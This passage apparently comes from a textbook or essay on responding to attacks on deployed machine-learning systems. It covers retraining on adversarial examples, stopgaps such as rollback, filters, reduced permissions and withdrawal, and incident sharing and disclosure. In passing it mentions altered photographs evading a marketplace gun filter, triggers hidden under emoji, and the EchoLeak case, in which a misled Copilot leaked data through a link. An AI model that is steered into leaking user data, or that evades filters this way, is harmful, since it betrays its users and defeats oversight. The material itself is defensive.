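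The obvious repair is to retrain the model on the attacks from an incident. Suppose the marketplace retrains its filter on 40 altered photographs from the seller, then tests it on 40 new ones made in the same way. If the filter blocks all 40 new ones, its true failure rate on such photographs is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. That figure doesn't apply if the seller searches for alterations that get past the retrained filter, or switches to a different method. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* compares this cycle of attacks and retraining to a game of whack-a-mole.

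New versions also take time to install. Suppose the marketplace's software removes a listing when the gun score is above 0.8, and the new filter gives many of the same guns a score of 0.7. The software will let them through until someone adjusts the threshold. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes systems that stored a model's outputs and had to run the old version alongside the new one until enough new data had accumulated. As a result, versions with known weaknesses often stayed in use for a long time.

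Responders therefore depend on stopgaps:

| Measure | When it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A recent update or poisoned data caused the problem | The earlier version probably has adversarial examples too |
| Add a filter | The attack has a recognizable form | Attackers can change the form or attack the filter |
| Reduce permissions | A misled agent could leak data or take harmful actions | The model can still give wrong answers |
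| Withdraw the model | The damage is worse than losing the service | The company needs another way to do the work |

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* recommends leaving the main model unchanged and putting separate defenses around it, because developers can update the defenses much faster. This is sensible in an emergency. If the seller hides triggers under emoji, a filter that sends gun-shaped objects with emoji to a human reviewer could be ready long before a new model. But the paper warns that filters built from models may themselves be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

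Reduced permissions could have stopped EchoLeak. If Copilot's software had been unable to contact any outside address, the link could not have delivered the data, but users would have lost any feature that needs outside addresses.

Withdrawing a model is the only measure that stops every attack on it. Microsoft did this with its chatbot Tay within 24 hours. Withdrawal may not be possible for models on phones or other devices that the company can't reach. It can also be expensive if people have to take over the model's work. Checking all 100,000 daily listings for 30 seconds each would require the marketplace to have about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day. Checking only the riskiest 2%, such as listings from new sellers, would take about two reviewers but would miss an attacker with an older account.

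Sharing what happened can help other companies prepare. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* proposed a public database of model failures, similar to CVE, with labelled examples that others could use for training. The Coalition for Secure AI points to MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as places to report attacks. It recommends removing personal data first, but says this extra work often discourages companies from sharing reports.

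It is also difficult to decide when to publish details of an attack. A company that finds a flaw in ordinary software can keep the details private until a fix is ready, but an adversarial weakness may never have a complete fix, and a published photograph that fools one gun filter may fool others. Sharing working examples privately with affected companies and publishing only a general description would reduce that risk, though smaller companies outside the group would learn less.
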